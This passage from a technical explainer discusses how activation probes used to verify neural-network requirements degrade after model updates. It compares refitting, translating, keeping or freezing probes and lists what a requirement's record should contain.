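The choice of layer and token position may also affect how long a probe keeps working. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, in one model trained with reinforcement learning, the largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 at layer 27. This is a problem for verification, which favours a late split. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that probes transferred with little loss when they read the text being judged, but only partly when they read the position where the answer forms.

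### Does refitting restore the reading?

It usually does. In 42 of Duan's cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a clearer case in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning. A new probe still separated reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly, but its direction was about 63 degrees from the old one. The task was easy, though, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.991. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the activations in the models Tsatsos checked, so it doesn't always move them this far.

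Translation without labels also worked well in Duan's tests, repairing all 111 probes that needed it. Duan set a low bar, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. But the best translations brought the personal-information probes back to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

In Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, small models trained on synthetic stories changed much faster. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored it, while a pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. Models this small may change faster than a large finished model would.

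Dingeto also describes a case that refitting can't fix. Training with an extra objective had made certain words easy to read from the activations of Pythia-160M, with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for new probes. Dingeto then continued with ordinary training on text. After 250 steps, newly fitted probes had AUCs of only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps their AUCs were close to those for a model never trained with the extra objective. Applying the objective at every tenth step preserved much of the readability. An engineer who trains concepts into a network may therefore have to include that training in every update.

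### Keep, refit, translate or freeze

After an update, an engineer has four main options.

| Option | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old probe | Labelled examples to test it | Drift since the last test, and scores that have shifted past the threshold |
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples for training and testing, and new alignment tests | A change in what the probe responds to |
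| Translate the probe | The old weights, and thousands of unlabelled inputs run through both models | Concepts that the new model has stopped encoding |
| Read a frozen copy of the old model | Running a second model on every input | Anything the new model encodes differently |

Refitting can sometimes reuse old labels. Labels for whether a photograph shows an octagon stay correct when the network changes, so an engineer can run the old training photographs through the new network. For "is a false claim", someone has to label what the new model writes, because it may make different kinds of mistakes from the old one.

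Refitting can also change what the requirement covers without changing its wording. Suppose the old octagon probe scored 0.6 × octagon + 0.4 × pole, and the refitted one scores 0.7 × octagon + 0.3 × red. The road worker's red stop sign, with no pole and an octagon strength of 0.7, scores 0.79 instead of 0.42, so "red and octagonal implies stop sign" now applies to it. If the new network violates the requirement more often than the old one, the network may be worse, or the requirement may cover more scenes.

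To tell these explanations apart, the engineer can score the same photographs with both probes, each on its own network, and inspect the photographs where the results differ. Running the old probe on the new network also helps. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) treats a probe fixed before reinforcement learning and a refitted probe as separate sources of evidence.

Translation stays closer to the old meaning, because the regression is fitted to reproduce the old reading for each input. But it may do so from the wrong information. If the new network no longer encodes octagons but does encode the word "STOP", the regression can predict the old octagon reading from the lettering. The translated probe would then indicate an octagon even though the new network doesn't encode the shape.

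Running the probe on a frozen copy of the old model, as Goodfire did to reward its model, keeps the probe's meaning fixed. The requirement then concerns what the old model represents, as with NeSAL's separate detector, and a verifier would have to analyse both the frozen copy and the updated model.

None of these options preserves an old proof, because the proof used the old final layer and a box computed from the old embeddings. Rerunning the verifier takes little compute when the final layer is as small as ResNet18's, but the engineer has to collect new embeddings first.

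### What a requirement's record should contain

An update can also change how the model uses a concept without changing the probe's reading. Laubrock found that probes could separate true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect that distinction. Post-training largely fixed the answers. An engineer who checked only the probe would have seen no difference, so the causal tests need repeating along with the alignment tests.

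| Entry | What to write down | What to do after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, including quantization and any LoRA weights | Treat any change as a reason to recheck |
| Layer | The layer and the token positions the probe reads | Test the probe there on labelled examples |
| Probe data | The examples, who labelled them and how the engineer fitted the probe | Label new examples if the concept concerns the model's own output |
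| Threshold | Its value and the harmless cases used to set it | Measure false alarms and misses again |
| Scope | The test set, or the limits of the box | Check whether new embeddings fall inside the box, and rerun any proof |
| Alignment tests | The counterfactual pairs and their results | Repeat them with the same pairs |
| Causal tests | The removals and swaps, with their random controls | Repeat them on the new weights |

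Duan showed that a statistical model can predict which probes are likely to fail before anyone tests them. When there are too many probes to check at once, engineers can use these predictions to decide which to check first, but the predictions can't replace the checks. Engineers also have to keep the old weights, which they need to translate the probe and to compare how the two versions process the same input.
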